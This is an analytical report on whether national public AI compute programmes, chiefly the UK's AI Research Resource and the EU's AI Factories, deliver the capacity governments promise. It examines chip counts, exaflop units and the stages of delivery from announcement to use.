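# Do national public compute programmes deliver what governments promise?

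## What governments promise and how delivery can be measured

A public compute programme is a government scheme that gives chosen users computing power for artificial intelligence, free or below the market price. Most users are university researchers, start-ups and public bodies. They receive time on AI accelerators, also known as GPUs, which are chips that do the parallel arithmetic needed to train AI models and to run trained models (inference). NVIDIA, an American company, makes most of the accelerators in these programmes.

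The UK has the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a set of publicly funded supercomputers. EuroHPC, a body that the EU runs with its member states, buys supercomputers and manages two larger schemes, the AI Factories and the AI Gigafactories. India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 and gave compute the largest share of the budget. In the United States, the National Science Foundation leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which is so far a pilot. Canada and South Korea run schemes of a different design.

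Governments describe their public compute programmes in chips, exaflops or billions spent. These figures are hard to compare and sometimes hard to check, because governments use different units and some figures cover existing machines while others cover planned ones.

### Why states pay for AI computing

AI supercomputers are expensive to build and run. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is the larger of the AIRR's first two supercomputers and has 5,448 accelerators. The country's largest GPU systems before it had a few hundred older chips each. Its designers, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, put the cost of the hardware and its prefabricated data centre at over £200 million in *Isambard-AI* (2024), and the cost of the whole service at over £300 million, including five to six years of electricity and staff. Commercial scale costs far more. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for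 Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) estimates that a single gigafactory, a facility with the computing power of 75,000 or more NVIDIA H100 chips, would cost at least €4–5 billion.

The hyperscalers, the few firms that run the biggest clouds, committed over $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025 alone, according to the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). In *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips*, You and Owen (2024) estimated how many of the best chips each of those companies owned. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures each chip's performance relative to one H100. Isambard-AI accounts for about one part in 2,750 of that total.

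The UK government does not expect to close this gap. It writes that public infrastructure will make up "only a small share" of national capacity, and argues that this share is needed for people the market serves badly. It describes public research systems as "routinely oversubscribed", which leads researchers to look elsewhere or attempt less. This modest argument is fairly strong, because a system much smaller than a gigafactory can serve a doctoral student who needs 64 chips for a month.

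National independence is the other motive. The UK government warns of becoming "over-reliant on foreign infrastructure", and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, spoke of "expanding our sovereign AI capabilities" when the government publicised its 2030 target. "Sovereign" can mean several things. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking defines sovereignty as the EU's ability to "master key technologies" and to keep control and oversight of a gigafactory. Its firm conditions concern law and management. Operational data must stay on EU territory, and an entity under EU control must lead each consortium. On hardware, it only encourages bidders to consider European chips for the second phase. The UK's Isambard-AI uses American accelerators. A state can therefore own the building and apply its own law there while still depending on one foreign supplier for the next upgrade.

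These motives call for different tests. If the aim is to help researchers, the test is how many hours of computing they actually get. If the aim is independence, a machine on national soil has some value as a reserve even when it is half idle. Governments usually cite both aims for the same programme, so they can point to whichever result looks better.

### Six stages from announcement to use

In this report, capacity is *announced* once a minister or agency names it in public, *funded* once a budget holder commits the money, and *contracted* once a supplier signs to provide it. It is *installed* once the chips are in place and working, *allocated* once the operator grants particular users time on them, and *used* once those users' jobs run. Utilisation measures this last stage as the share of available chips or chip-hours that users consume.

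The number of chips in Isambard-AI differed greatly between these stages. In mid-July 2023 the University of Bristol proposed a machine of 3,000 chips. The government asked for the largest system that the site's 5 megawatts of power could supply, and announced the award on 13 September. A month later the university gave the contract to the manufacturer HPE, which worked with NVIDIA to fit 5,448 chips within the power limit. Engineers switched on the first 168 of them on 26 March 2024. For months afterwards, accurate reports of the number of new AI chips in Britain could differ 32-fold, depending on whether they counted the 5,448 contracted or the 168 installed.

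Work on the main site began in June 2024, and NVIDIA dates the full system's start to June 2025, about half a year later than the designers had expected. When the government formally launched the machine in July 2025, more than 80 teams had applied to use it, according to insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA 'Isambard-AI' Supercomputer Launched in UK*. The operator still had to allocate computing time to applicants, and a team that lacks engineers or clean data can leave its allocated hours unused.

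The gigafactory tender of July 2026 has a similar gap between money already set aside and money that may come later. EuroHPC wants seven consortia. In the first phase, four must each install at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and three at least 40,000, for a total of at least 220,000. In the second phase, the minimums rise to 75,000 and 100,000, for a total of at least 600,000. The EU has set aside €1 billion for the first phase, which member states must at least match, but the second phase depends on the EU's next long-term budget. A headline could therefore cite the tender for either 220,000 or 600,000 chips, though none had been contracted when the tender was published.

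India's official count also measures an early stage of delivery. It covers "onboarded" chips, which private providers have agreed to offer through a government portal, whether or not anyone has installed or used them.

High utilisation does not prove that a programme has succeeded, because an operator can keep a machine full by admitting many small jobs that would have run well elsewhere. The UK government criticises its own past allocation rules for putting "system utilisation over outcomes". Low utilisation is more informative, because it means the state has paid for capacity that its chosen users could not or did not want to use.

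### How a state can obtain computing

A state can own the machines, as the UK does with Isambard-AI and as the EU does jointly with member states in its AI Factories. Ownership gives the state full control over who gets computing time, but it also leaves the state with hardware that ages quickly. When Bristol ordered Isambard-AI in 2023, the H100 generation was the most capable with mature software. By the index in EuroHPC's 2026 tender, one of NVIDIA's newest chips is equivalent to seven H100s. The UK government noted in July 2025 that most of its public research systems would reach end of life within 18 months.

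India subsidises private clouds instead of building its own. Companies keep the chips, and the state pays part of the hourly price for approved users. Nominal capacity can therefore grow quickly. The difficulty comes later, when providers must keep the chips available and approved users must use them.

The EU has chosen a third route for the gigafactories, acting as an anchor customer that commits in advance to buy part of a facility's output, which makes it easier for the builder to raise money. Private consortia pay for construction and operation. EuroHPC and the member states buy a guaranteed share of computing time for five years, and they start paying only when the facility is ready to operate. Public funds therefore bear little of the risk of a late building, but the programme depends on private investors, who may decide not to build. Because the state buys only a share of the time,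 public users will receive less computing capacity than the number of chips in the facility suggests.

The US government has mostly acted as a broker. An agency matches researchers with computing capacity that companies and federal laboratories contribute. This costs the state little, but it lasts only as long as the owners are willing to contribute. Canada pays part of the computing bills of firms that find their own supplier, while South Korea buys accelerators in bulk and places them with operators. Subsidies can go unclaimed, and chips bought in bulk can't be used until they have buildings and electricity.

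Programmes also mix these methods. The UK government plans to keep dedicated supercomputers at the core of the AIRR, rent cloud capacity for inference and for peaks in demand, and invite private partners to design, build and perhaps operate new machines. The mix affects how capacity is counted, because a state-owned machine still exists the year after a target date, but rented capacity ends with the contract.

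### The units

The number of chips is the simplest unit, but it has become the least informative because accelerators differ so much. In the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's index, one smaller server card scores 0.68, the H100 1.00, Google's seventh-generation TPU 3.34, NVIDIA's GB200 3.44 and NVIDIA's Rubin 7.27. Ten thousand accelerators could therefore be equivalent to anywhere from 6,800 to 72,700 H100s.

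H100-equivalents correct for this: multiply the number of chips by each chip's performance relative to an H100, and add up the results. The difficulty lies in the word "performance". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100. You and Owen, writing for the same group in 2024, used 16-bit numbers. EuroHPC has a more elaborate method, which also covers the speed at which a chip can read its memory. For each number format it calculates

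P = 1 / (1/(I × B/f) + 1/C)

where C is the chip's arithmetic speed in that format, B is its memory bandwidth, I is the number of operations per byte read, and f is a fixed factor of 0.001. The formula works like two pipes in series: whichever is narrower, memory or arithmetic, limits the flow. EuroHPC then takes a weighted sum of the results, with 37.5% of the weight on 8-bit formats, 35% on 16-bit, 22.5% on 4-bit and 5% on 32-bit, and divides by the H100's score of 501.08. A chip that cannot handle 4-bit numbers scores zero on that part.

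The method used to convert chips into H100-equivalents can change the result considerably. Epoch AI counts Google's TPU as about 2.3 H100s, while EuroHPC counts it as 3.34. The gap is small for Isambard-AI, whose GH200 chips each combine an H100 with a conventional processor and somewhat faster memory. Epoch AI's method counts the machine as 5,448 H100s, and EuroHPC's formula gives about 6,000 using NVIDIA's published specifications.

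Governments often prefer to state computing capacity in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, but calculations vary in precision. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, which is enough for much of the training and running of AI models. Climate simulations and similar science usually need 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits and which chips process far more slowly. "AI exaflops" refers to low-precision calculations. The TOP500 list, which ranks the world's supercomputers, uses a 64-bit test called Linpack.

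Isambard-AI in Bristol is rated at 21 AI exaflops, but it reached 216.5 petaflops, or 0.2165 exaflops, on the Linpack benchmark, according to TOP500. The AI figure is 97 times larger and is essentially the number of chips multiplied by the manufacturer's peak rate, whereas the Linpack figure is measured. The fastest computer in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflops on Linpack. Isambard-AI's AI figure is nearly ten times that number, although the machine has about a tenth of LineShine's speed on Linpack.

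Exaflops and H100-equivalents describe the size of a machine, but users receive time on it, measured in GPU-hours (one chip for one hour). Isambard-AI could supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours in a year if every chip ran continuously. Because an hour on one type of chip can provide more computing than an hour on another, EuroHPC will compare bidders by dividing each hourly price by the chip's index score. A Rubin at €7.27 an hour would cost the same, relative to its performance, as an H100 at €1. GPU-hours also don't show whether the chips work together. One chip for 5,000 hours and 5,000 chips for one hour both total 5,000 GPU-hours, but only the second arrangement is useful for training a very large model.

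### Working through the 420-exaflop target

In July 2025 the UK government promised to spend over £1 billion on expanding the AI Research Resource (AIRR) twenty-fold, from 21 AI exaflops in 2025 to 420 by 2030. To explain the unit, the government compares the total to a billion people with calculators working for 13,316 years, but it does not state the number format, which greatly affects how many exaflops a given machine is rated at.

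Isambard-AI supplies 21 exaflops from 5,448 chips, or about 3.9 petaflops per chip (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops). At that rate, 420 exaflops would take about 109,000 chips, twenty times as many as Isambard-AI has.

The rate matches NVIDIA's data, which list the GH200 at 3,958 teraflops (3.96 petaflops) for 8-bit arithmetic "with sparsity" and at 1,979 without. Sparsity lets the chip skip multiplications by zero, but it doubles the speed only if the model's developers have first set half of the relevant numbers to zero in a regular pattern. Many workloads do not meet this condition. The UK's figure of 21 exaflops therefore assumes sparsity, and the machine's "dense" speed, without sparsity, is about 10.8 exaflops.

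The AIRR of 2030 will use newer chips than those of 2023. NVIDIA rates a GB200 module, which has two accelerators, at 20 petaflops for 8-bit numbers, or 10 per accelerator, and at twice that for sparse 4-bit numbers. For the Rubin, NVIDIA lists three rates that a government could quote. The table shows how many chips each rate would require.

| Accelerator | Number format | Petaflops per chip | Chips for 420 exaflops |
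|---|---|---|---|
| GH200 (Isambard-AI) | 8-bit, sparse | 3.9 | 109,000 |
| GB200 | 8-bit, sparse | 10 | 42,000 |
| GB200 | 4-bit, sparse | 20 | 21,000 |
| Rubin | 8-bit, dense | 17.5 | 24,000 |
| Rubin | 4-bit, dense (training) | 35 | 12,000 |
| Rubin | 4-bit, sparse (inference) | 50 | 8,400 |

Reaching 420 AI exaflops could take anywhere from 8,400 to 109,000 chips, depending on the chip and the number format used to rate it. Most of the difference is real progress, because a Rubin does far more work than a GH200, but some of it comes only from the change of format. If the government bought 8,400 Rubins and counted them at the sparse 4-bit rate, it would meet its target of 420. In dense 8-bit terms, they would supply 147 exaflops, nearly fourteen times Isambard-AI's 10.8. By EuroHPC's index, the increase would be about ten times. On either measure, the government would miss its target of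 a twenty-fold increase. Multiplying Isambard-AI's dense 8-bit speed by twenty would take about 12,300 Rubins.

The difference also affects power demand and cost. Isambard-AI draws just under 5 megawatts, so twenty copies would need about 100. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site includes 40,000 Rubins, so 8,400 would need around 21 megawatts. At Isambard-AI's hardware price, the extra 399 exaflops would cost about £3.8 billion, but the government has budgeted a little over £1 billion. Its plan works only if the price of a counted exaflop falls to roughly a quarter of what Bristol paid, or if private partners cover part of the cost. Newer chips may well lower the price that much, but the budget also gives officials a reason to count in the most flattering format.

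NVIDIA is working with the company Noetra on a Japanese national project that would use 27,500 Rubin GPUs. If completed, that project alone would provide 481 exaflops at the dense 8-bit rate.

The baseline for the roadmap's target of 420 exaflops is less certain than it looks. At Isambard-AI's launch, in the same month as the roadmap, the university gave a combined 23 exaflops for Isambard-AI and Dawn, the AIRR's other machine, in Cambridge. Twenty times that would be 460. The roadmap's single figure also replaced an earlier target of "at least 20x by 2030", which the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* repeats. The press release about the target describes 420 as the future level of "the UK's compute capacity", but in the roadmap the number covers only the AIRR, and the government expects private firms to own the vast majority of the country's chips.

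Whether Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops count towards the 2030 total depends on when in that year the total is measured. The machine went fully live in mid-2025 and its designers planned for five to six years of service, so its planned life ends in 2030 or 2031.

### What a testable promise contains

An outsider can check a promise of public compute only if the government states a unit, a baseline, a date and a stage, such as contracted, installed or used. The government has to give the number format and say whether the figure assumes sparsity, or cite a published conversion such as EuroHPC's. It also has to list the machines in the baseline, and should give the date as a specific day. A signed contract would show that the compute was contracted, an acceptance test that it was installed, and the operator's logs that it was used.

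The UK target gives a year, but its unit is incomplete, its baseline is disputable, and it doesn't specify a stage of delivery, though "capacity" most naturally means installed capacity. The government could fix this by promising that on 31 December 2030 the AIRR will have installed, or hold under contract for immediate use, the equivalent of 109,000 H100s in dense 8-bit arithmetic, compared with 5,448 at Isambard-AI in July 2025. To cover use as well, it could add a yearly figure for the hours researchers used. Utilisation would be that figure divided by about 955 million, the number of H100-hours that 109,000 H100-equivalents would supply in a year at full load.

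## The UK: supercomputers the state pays for

The British government buys public AI supercomputers outright, and universities run them for users who pay nothing. The government promised to expand these machines in 2023, cancelled most of the expansion in 2024, and promised a larger one in 2025. By April 2026 it had added no chips under the 2025 promise.

### Pledged, shelved and restored

In 2023 an official review found significant shortages of publicly owned computing. It recommended an exascale supercomputer, one that reaches at least an exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic, and separate machines for AI. According to *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a page by the technology trade association techUK, the review led to the AIRR and its first two machines, Isambard-AI and Dawn. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site for the exascale machine.

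In August 2024, a month after taking office, the new Labour government shelved about £1.3 billion of these plans: £800 million for Edinburgh and £500 million for expanding the AIRR. Ministers argued that the Conservatives had announced the projects without setting money aside, which the Conservatives denied. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) calls the dispute over Edinburgh's funding "protracted". Nobody had signed a contract for either project. Isambard-AI and Dawn, which suppliers were already building, went ahead.

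The government reversed course within a year. In January 2025 it promised to expand the AIRR at least twenty-fold by 2030. That June its Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, gave Edinburgh up to £750 million (UK government, *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*). The Prime Minister had just committed an extra £1 billion to the AIRR. On 17 July ministers formally opened the AIRR and named Edinburgh the first National Supercomputing Centre (UK government, *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs*). The new budgets total about £1.75 billion, compared with the £1.3 billion that was cancelled, but Edinburgh had lost ten months.

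### No new chips in the first nine months

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave Parliament the AIRR's chip numbers for three dates in a written answer of 27 April 2026, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces. In July 2024 Bristol was still building Isambard-AI, and Cambridge's Dawn was only partly operational, with about 400 of its Intel accelerators open to early users. By July 2025 Isambard-AI had about 5,448 NVIDIA chips and Dawn about 1,024 Intel ones. Neither number had changed by April 2026, fifteen months after the government promised to multiply the AIRR's capacity by twenty.

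Three months before that answer, the UK government had given a more positive account in *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the plan of the same name. It reported meeting its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions. For public supercomputing, it cited the launch of Isambard-AI, up to £250 million earmarked for cloud capacity, and a decision to buy more capacity for Cambridge. Of these, only Isambard-AI was running. The government presents it as progress on the twenty-fold promise, but the machine's 21 AI exaflops are the baseline for that promise, and the previous government had awarded the project to Bristol sixteen months before the plan existed. The number of commitments met can rise when a minister sets money aside or opens a tender, so it is a poor guide to how much computing researchers can use.

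For the same anniversary, the UK government published an infographic showing a tenfold increase in capacity, from 2 AI exaflops in 2024 to 21 in 2025. Capacity did grow about that much, but the figures seem to cover different machines. The 2024 figure matches Dawn alone, and the 2025 figure is for Isambard-AI alone. The 2024 figure also overstates the available capacity if it describes mid-2024, when fewer than half of Dawn's chips were open to anyone.

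### The Cambridge upgrade

On 26 January 2026, ministers promised £36 million to increase the AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring (UK government, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*). The money would pay for MI355X accelerators from AMD, NVIDIA's main rival, in Dell servers.

The upgrade became a separate supercomputer called Zenith. The University of Cambridge hosted its official launch in June, which the minister James Frith and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended. In the university's *Zenith*, computing staff describe 18 months of work before the launch, so the project was about a year old when ministers announced the money.

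The University of Cambridge installed Zenith roughly on time but opened it to researchers two or three months late. An earlier university user guide described the machine as "not yet available for projects". The current one, the *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, dates early access to August 2026 and directs applicants to the government and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder.

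Capacity at Cambridge probably did not grow sixfold. The government's announcement gave no chip count, but the June 2026 TOP500 list includes a new Cambridge system with Zenith's components and 156,672 cores, counting the accelerators' compute units. Each Zenith node has 128 processor cores and eight accelerators with 256 compute units each, or 2,176 in total, so the system has exactly 72 nodes and 576 accelerators.

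A sixfold increase on Dawn's 2 AI exaflops would bring Cambridge to about 12, so each of Zenith's 576 chips would have to supply more than 17 petaflops. NVIDIA's GB200, a chip of about the same age, reaches 10 petaflops in the sparse 8-bit format used to rate Isambard-AI. If Zenith's AMD chips match that, they add about 5.8 exaflops and bring Cambridge to roughly four times Dawn's capacity. The total could reach six times Dawn's if the government counts in 4-bit numbers, or if Zenith has more chips than its TOP500 entry lists.

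The AIRR also shares Zenith with another programme, the National Compute Resource, which paid part of the cost. Cambridge designed Zenith for scientists who run simulations as well as for AI researchers. Dawn's place in the AIRR is uncertain. The UK government's current *AI Research Resource* page lists access to Isambard-AI and Zenith but not Dawn, though Cambridge's guide still covers logging in to Dawn. If Dawn is leaving the AIRR, Zenith is partly a replacement, and Cambridge's capacity has only about tripled.

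Zenith makes AMD the AIRR's third chip supplier, after NVIDIA and Intel. The government values this as protection against depending on one type of technology, but it takes users some extra time. Programs written in PyTorch, the most common software for building AI models, generally run unchanged on AMD chips. But PyTorch's standard tool for launching large jobs does not yet work across more than one Zenith node, and Cambridge asks researchers to compile other GPU code with AMD's tools.

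### Edinburgh

The Edinburgh supercomputer will serve science in general. Like the AIRR's machines, it will rely on GPUs, but it is not part of the AIRR, so it doesn't count towards the 420-exaflop target. UKRI will own it, and EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, will host it.

Construction had begun by 25 June 2026 (EPCC, *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh*, 2026), and the builders had finished the frame by September (EPCC, *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build*, 2026). They are expanding the power capacity of an existing computer room from 6 to 30 megawatts. The supercomputer will have 24 of those, nearly five times what Isambard-AI draws. The site has had a large enough power supply since 2020, so the government could revive the project without waiting for a new grid connection.

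The tender for the machine opened at the end of July 2026. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, writes in the centre's newsletter that he expects to announce a winner in early 2027 and begin service in the first quarter of 2028 (EPCC (2026)). If the timetable holds, Edinburgh will get its machine more than four years after ministers first chose the city.

ARCHER2, the national supercomputer that Edinburgh runs now, will close in November 2026, according to EPCC. Parsons calls it inexplicable that UKRI chose to shut it more than a year before its successor arrives. He sees one benefit in the delay, since researchers have had several extra years to adapt their software to GPUs.

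### The next AIRR machine

The government announced another £750 million supercomputer in June 2026, separate from Edinburgh's and part of the AIRR. It is the largest item in the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), and ministers describe it in the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* as one of the most advanced in the world "when deployed in 2030". It will combine different kinds of processor, and the government wants British-designed chips to be a crucial part of it.

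The state has begun to buy those chips. In December 2026 it awarded £146.8 million to three British firms, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, through an advance market commitment, an early promise to buy a product so that its developers can afford to finish it. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026), the machine's first phase will start in early 2028 and include this hardware. The government published no delivery timetable for the individual firms.

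These awards equal about a fifth of the machine's budget. They may be sensible industrial policy, but they make the capacity target riskier because researchers will depend on products that the firms have yet to bring to market. Nation.Cymru's *UK to put £750m towards supercomputer to lead the way* puts the plan's total at £1.1 billion, including £400 million for new kinds of AI chip. Since £750 million and £400 million together exceed that total, at least some of the chip money seems to come out of the supercomputer's budget.

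It is also unclear how much money remains for anything else. The government budgeted "over £1 billion" for the AIRR's expansion. The £750 million for the new machine, the £250 million for cloud capacity and the £36 million for Cambridge add up to £1.04 billion, which would use up nearly all of it. But the government calls the £750 million "new". If that means it is additional to the 2025 budget, roughly £700 million is still free for other machines.

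### The growth that 2030 now requires

The AIRR did not grow in its first months, so it has to grow faster later to reach 420 AI exaflops. The table shows the average yearly growth it would need. The last row counts Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops plus 2 for Dawn and an estimated 5.8 for Zenith.

| Starting point | AI exaflops | Growth per year to the end of 2030 | Growth per year to the start of 2030 |
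|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of 2025 | 21 | 72% | 95% |
| End of 2026, baseline only | 21 | 111% | 171% |
| End of 2026, with Dawn and Zenith | 29 | 95% | 144% |

Even with Zenith, capacity has to almost double every year for four years. If the government meant the start of 2030, capacity has to multiply by nearly two and a half every year.

AIRR capacity arrives in jumps, though, as it did in 2025, and one very large machine could meet the target on the day it opens. The target therefore depends mostly on the £750 million supercomputer. To supply the missing 391 exaflops by itself, it would have to cost no more than £1.9 million per exaflop, compared with £10.7 million for Isambard-AI. Newer chips, lower-precision counting and rented cloud capacity can cover much of this difference. But opening the machine in stages from 2028 to 2030 leaves little room for delay, and Edinburgh's first attempt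 showed how long a British supercomputer can take.

### What users have received

Isambard-AI is the best evidence for the British approach. In its first year the £225 million machine supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. The projects include language models for Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, research on Alzheimer's disease with NHS data, and a system that monitors dairy cows for early signs of illness. The UK government expects to have invested about £350 million in the Bristol and Cambridge clusters by 2030.

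An evaluation that the government commissioned from the consultancy London Economics, and published in November 2026, is also favourable. Salmon reports that the consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of public infrastructure. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. Around two-fifths of users credited the AIRR with new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access.

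These answers came from people who had received something valuable for free, so they were likely to be positive. They also don't show what the same researchers would have done without the AIRR. A companion report estimates that Britain's public investments in AI compute will return £6 for every £1 spent, but that estimate depends on the same unknown. The counts of users and projects are more reliable, though they don't measure how many chip-hours anyone used.

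Bristol reports that every call for access has been oversubscribed. London Economics found that there was enough capacity in the early period it studied, but that demand indicators "already appear constrained by system capacity". One reason is that Sovereign AI, the government's venture fund, gives start-ups time on the same machines. Free computing will always attract more requests than a priced service would, so oversubscription alone does not show how much larger the AIRR should be.

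The government has also commissioned a forecast of demand, but its numbers are hard to believe. The consultancy Technopolis estimates that the UK now needs 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. Meeting current demand would take about four million H100s running around the clock, more than a quarter of the world total that Epoch AI estimated in January 2026. Meeting the 2031 demand would take about 125 million. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand. That would be at least 5 billion hours a year, but Isambard-AI can supply at most 47.7 million. The 15% may be a share only of the computing that survey respondents reported, and Technopolis warns that existing users of national facilities probably dominate its survey.

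### Machines that cannot be exchanged

Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from eleventh to fifteenth in the ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th, because other owners installed newer machines. A state that buys its chips keeps them until it funds replacements, and in Britain that funding depends on a Spending Review or on a new government with other priorities.

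The £250 million for cloud capacity is a partial remedy, since the AIRR could rent newer chips each time a contract ends. It would also make the programme easier to cut. In 2024 ministers cancelled planned computers but kept those already under construction. A future government could save money by letting a cloud contract lapse, with no building to abandon, whereas the chips in Bristol would keep working as long as someone paid for staff and electricity.

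## The EU's AI Factories: jointly owned supercomputers

The EU also buys public supercomputers, but it shares the cost of each one with national governments. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) has chosen 19 sites for its AI Factories since December 2024. By the end of August 2026 it had signed contracts for new machines at six of them. Start-ups have been using the first AI Factories since April 2025, but nearly all of their computing has come from machines that EuroHPC or the host centres ordered before the scheme began.

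### How an AI Factory works

An AI Factory consists of a supercomputer and a team that helps people use it. EuroHPC pays half the cost of buying, installing and maintaining the machine, and the host country or a group of countries pays the rest. Each side allocates a share of the computing time in proportion to its investment.

The most expensive machine so far is LUMI-AI, planned for Kajaani in northern Finland. EuroHPC JU (2026) puts its budget at €387.8 million. A consortium of Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pays half. CSC, Finland's national computing centre, will host the machine. EuroHPC will own it, according to CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*.

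The support team can start work before the new machine arrives. The team at HammerHAI, the AI Factory in Stuttgart, has offered trial time on its partners' computers, access to language models, training courses, and advice on AI ethics and risk management (full list in EuroHPC JU, 2026). These services are free for start-ups and small firms. EuroHPC has also chosen 13 "Antennas", national centres that connect their own users to the network. One, at EPCC in Edinburgh, works with HammerHAI.

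### From selection to contract

EuroHPC chose seven sites in December 2024, six in March 2025 and six more in October 2025. It plans 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade, according to EUSPA's slides on its programmes, *High-Performance Computing AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). The LUMI-AI contract, signed on 31 August 2026, was the sixth to be signed, so ten of the sixteen projects still had no supplier. All six contracts were for sites chosen in December 2024.

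The table covers these six machines and LISA, an extension of the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna that EuroHPC ordered earlier.

| Machine and site | Budget | Tender opened | Contract | Promised date | Latest announced stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, Bologna | €50m | September 2024 | May 2025 | Late 2025 | Inaugurated June 2026 |
| MareNostrum 5 upgrade, Barcelona | €129m | July 2025 | January 2026 | Installation from early 2026 | Contracted |
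| HammerHAI, Stuttgart | €55m | April 2025 | March 2026 | Operation in second half of 2026 | Contracted |
| Mimer, Linköping | €30m | May 2025 | April 2026 | Installation later in 2026 | Contracted |
| IT4LIA, Bologna | €290m | October 2025 | April 2026 | None given | Deployment under way in June 2026 |
| MeluXina-AI, Luxembourg | €80m | February 2026 | July 2026 | Installation from autumn 2026 | Contracted |
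| LUMI-AI, Kajaani | €388m | May 2025 | August 2026 | Second half of 2027 | Contracted |

When EuroHPC signed the six contracts, it gave an opening date for only two machines, HammerHAI and LUMI-AI. For three others, it said only when installation would start, which can be many months before the first user logs in.

The six sites took 13 to 20 months to get from selection to contract. In Luxembourg most of the delay came before the tender, which opened 14 months after selection; EuroHPC JU (2026) announced the contract five months later. In Kajaani the tender took 15 months. Having six countries fund the Kajaani system, LUMI-AI, may have slowed the tender, but the number of funders explains only part of the difference. Spain, Portugal and Türkiye share the national half of the funding for the Barcelona upgrade, and EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed to Boost MareNostrum 5's AI Capabilities* (2026)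 dates its contract only six months after the tender. Stuttgart, which has only German funders, took eleven months.

If the later rounds move at the same speed, the sites selected in March 2025 will sign by about November 2026, and those selected in October 2025 will sign between November 2026 and June 2027. Much of the new capacity would then open in 2027 or 2028. In March 2026 the slides still listed the AI Factories as becoming "gradually operational" during the year, which is true only if "operational" includes services on older computers.

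LISA is the only new machine that has gone through nearly all the stages. The contractor was due to deploy it in late 2025, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *EuroHPC Announces AI-Optimized Upgrade for Leonardo Supercomputer*. EuroHPC inaugurated it on 11 June 2026 and expected to open it to users that summer (EuroHPC JU's *Inauguration of SOL, a New Quantum Computer Together with LISA* (2026)). The inauguration came about half a year late, 21 months after the tender. Isambard-AI, which has four times as many accelerators, took 22 months from the government's award to its formal launch.

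The money is also at different stages. The six contracts have a combined budget of about €972 million. According to the slides, the AI Factories and Antennas have "mobilised" €2.6 billion, and total investment in EuroHPC's supercomputers and AI Factories is around €10 billion for 2021–2027. That total includes general-purpose supercomputers, and the AI Factory contracts so far make up about a tenth of it, although *The European Union's AI Factories* (Lemke and Schneider, 2025) describes the €10 billion as already invested in AI Factories.

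### The machines that were already there

When the first AI Factories opened in April 2025, they relied on supercomputers that EuroHPC already had: Leonardo in Bologna, LUMI in Kajaani, MeluXina in Luxembourg and MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. MareNostrum 5 had 4,480 H100-generation NVIDIA accelerators.

The largest European machine, JUPITER, also predates the scheme. It is at the Jülich research centre in western Germany and has 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Britain's Isambard-AI, which uses the same type. EuroHPC ordered JUPITER as a general scientific supercomputer and later chose Jülich as the site of Germany's second AI Factory, with JUPITER at its centre.

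JUPITER ranked fifth in the TOP500 in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). It was also fifth in June 2026 and fourth in June 2025. It sustains one exaflop at 64-bit precision (EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers*). Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers* adds that it is the most energy-efficient exascale machine, and that two research projects run on it were nominated for Gordon Bell Awards, among the most prestigious prizes in supercomputing. The nominations are better evidence of delivery than the ranking, because a machine can keep its rank without doing useful work.

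EuroHPC expects Alice Recoque, Europe's second exascale supercomputer after JUPITER, to arrive in France in 2027. EuroHPC's list of twelve supercomputers includes both, along with DAEDALUS in Greece and Arrhenius in Sweden, which entered the TOP500 in June 2026 (EuroHPC JU's *Press Releases*). The list stayed at twelve from January to August 2026 while EuroHPC signed six AI Factory contracts, so it evidently leaves out the AI Factories' own machines. An older programme paid for JUPITER, so politicians are wrong to cite it as a success of the AI Factories.

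### What the AI Factories add

LISA has 1,328 accelerators, less than 5% of the number in JUPITER and the older part of MareNostrum 5 combined. EuroHPC describes it as its first set of machines designed for AI from the start, and it counts towards the AI Factory in Bologna.

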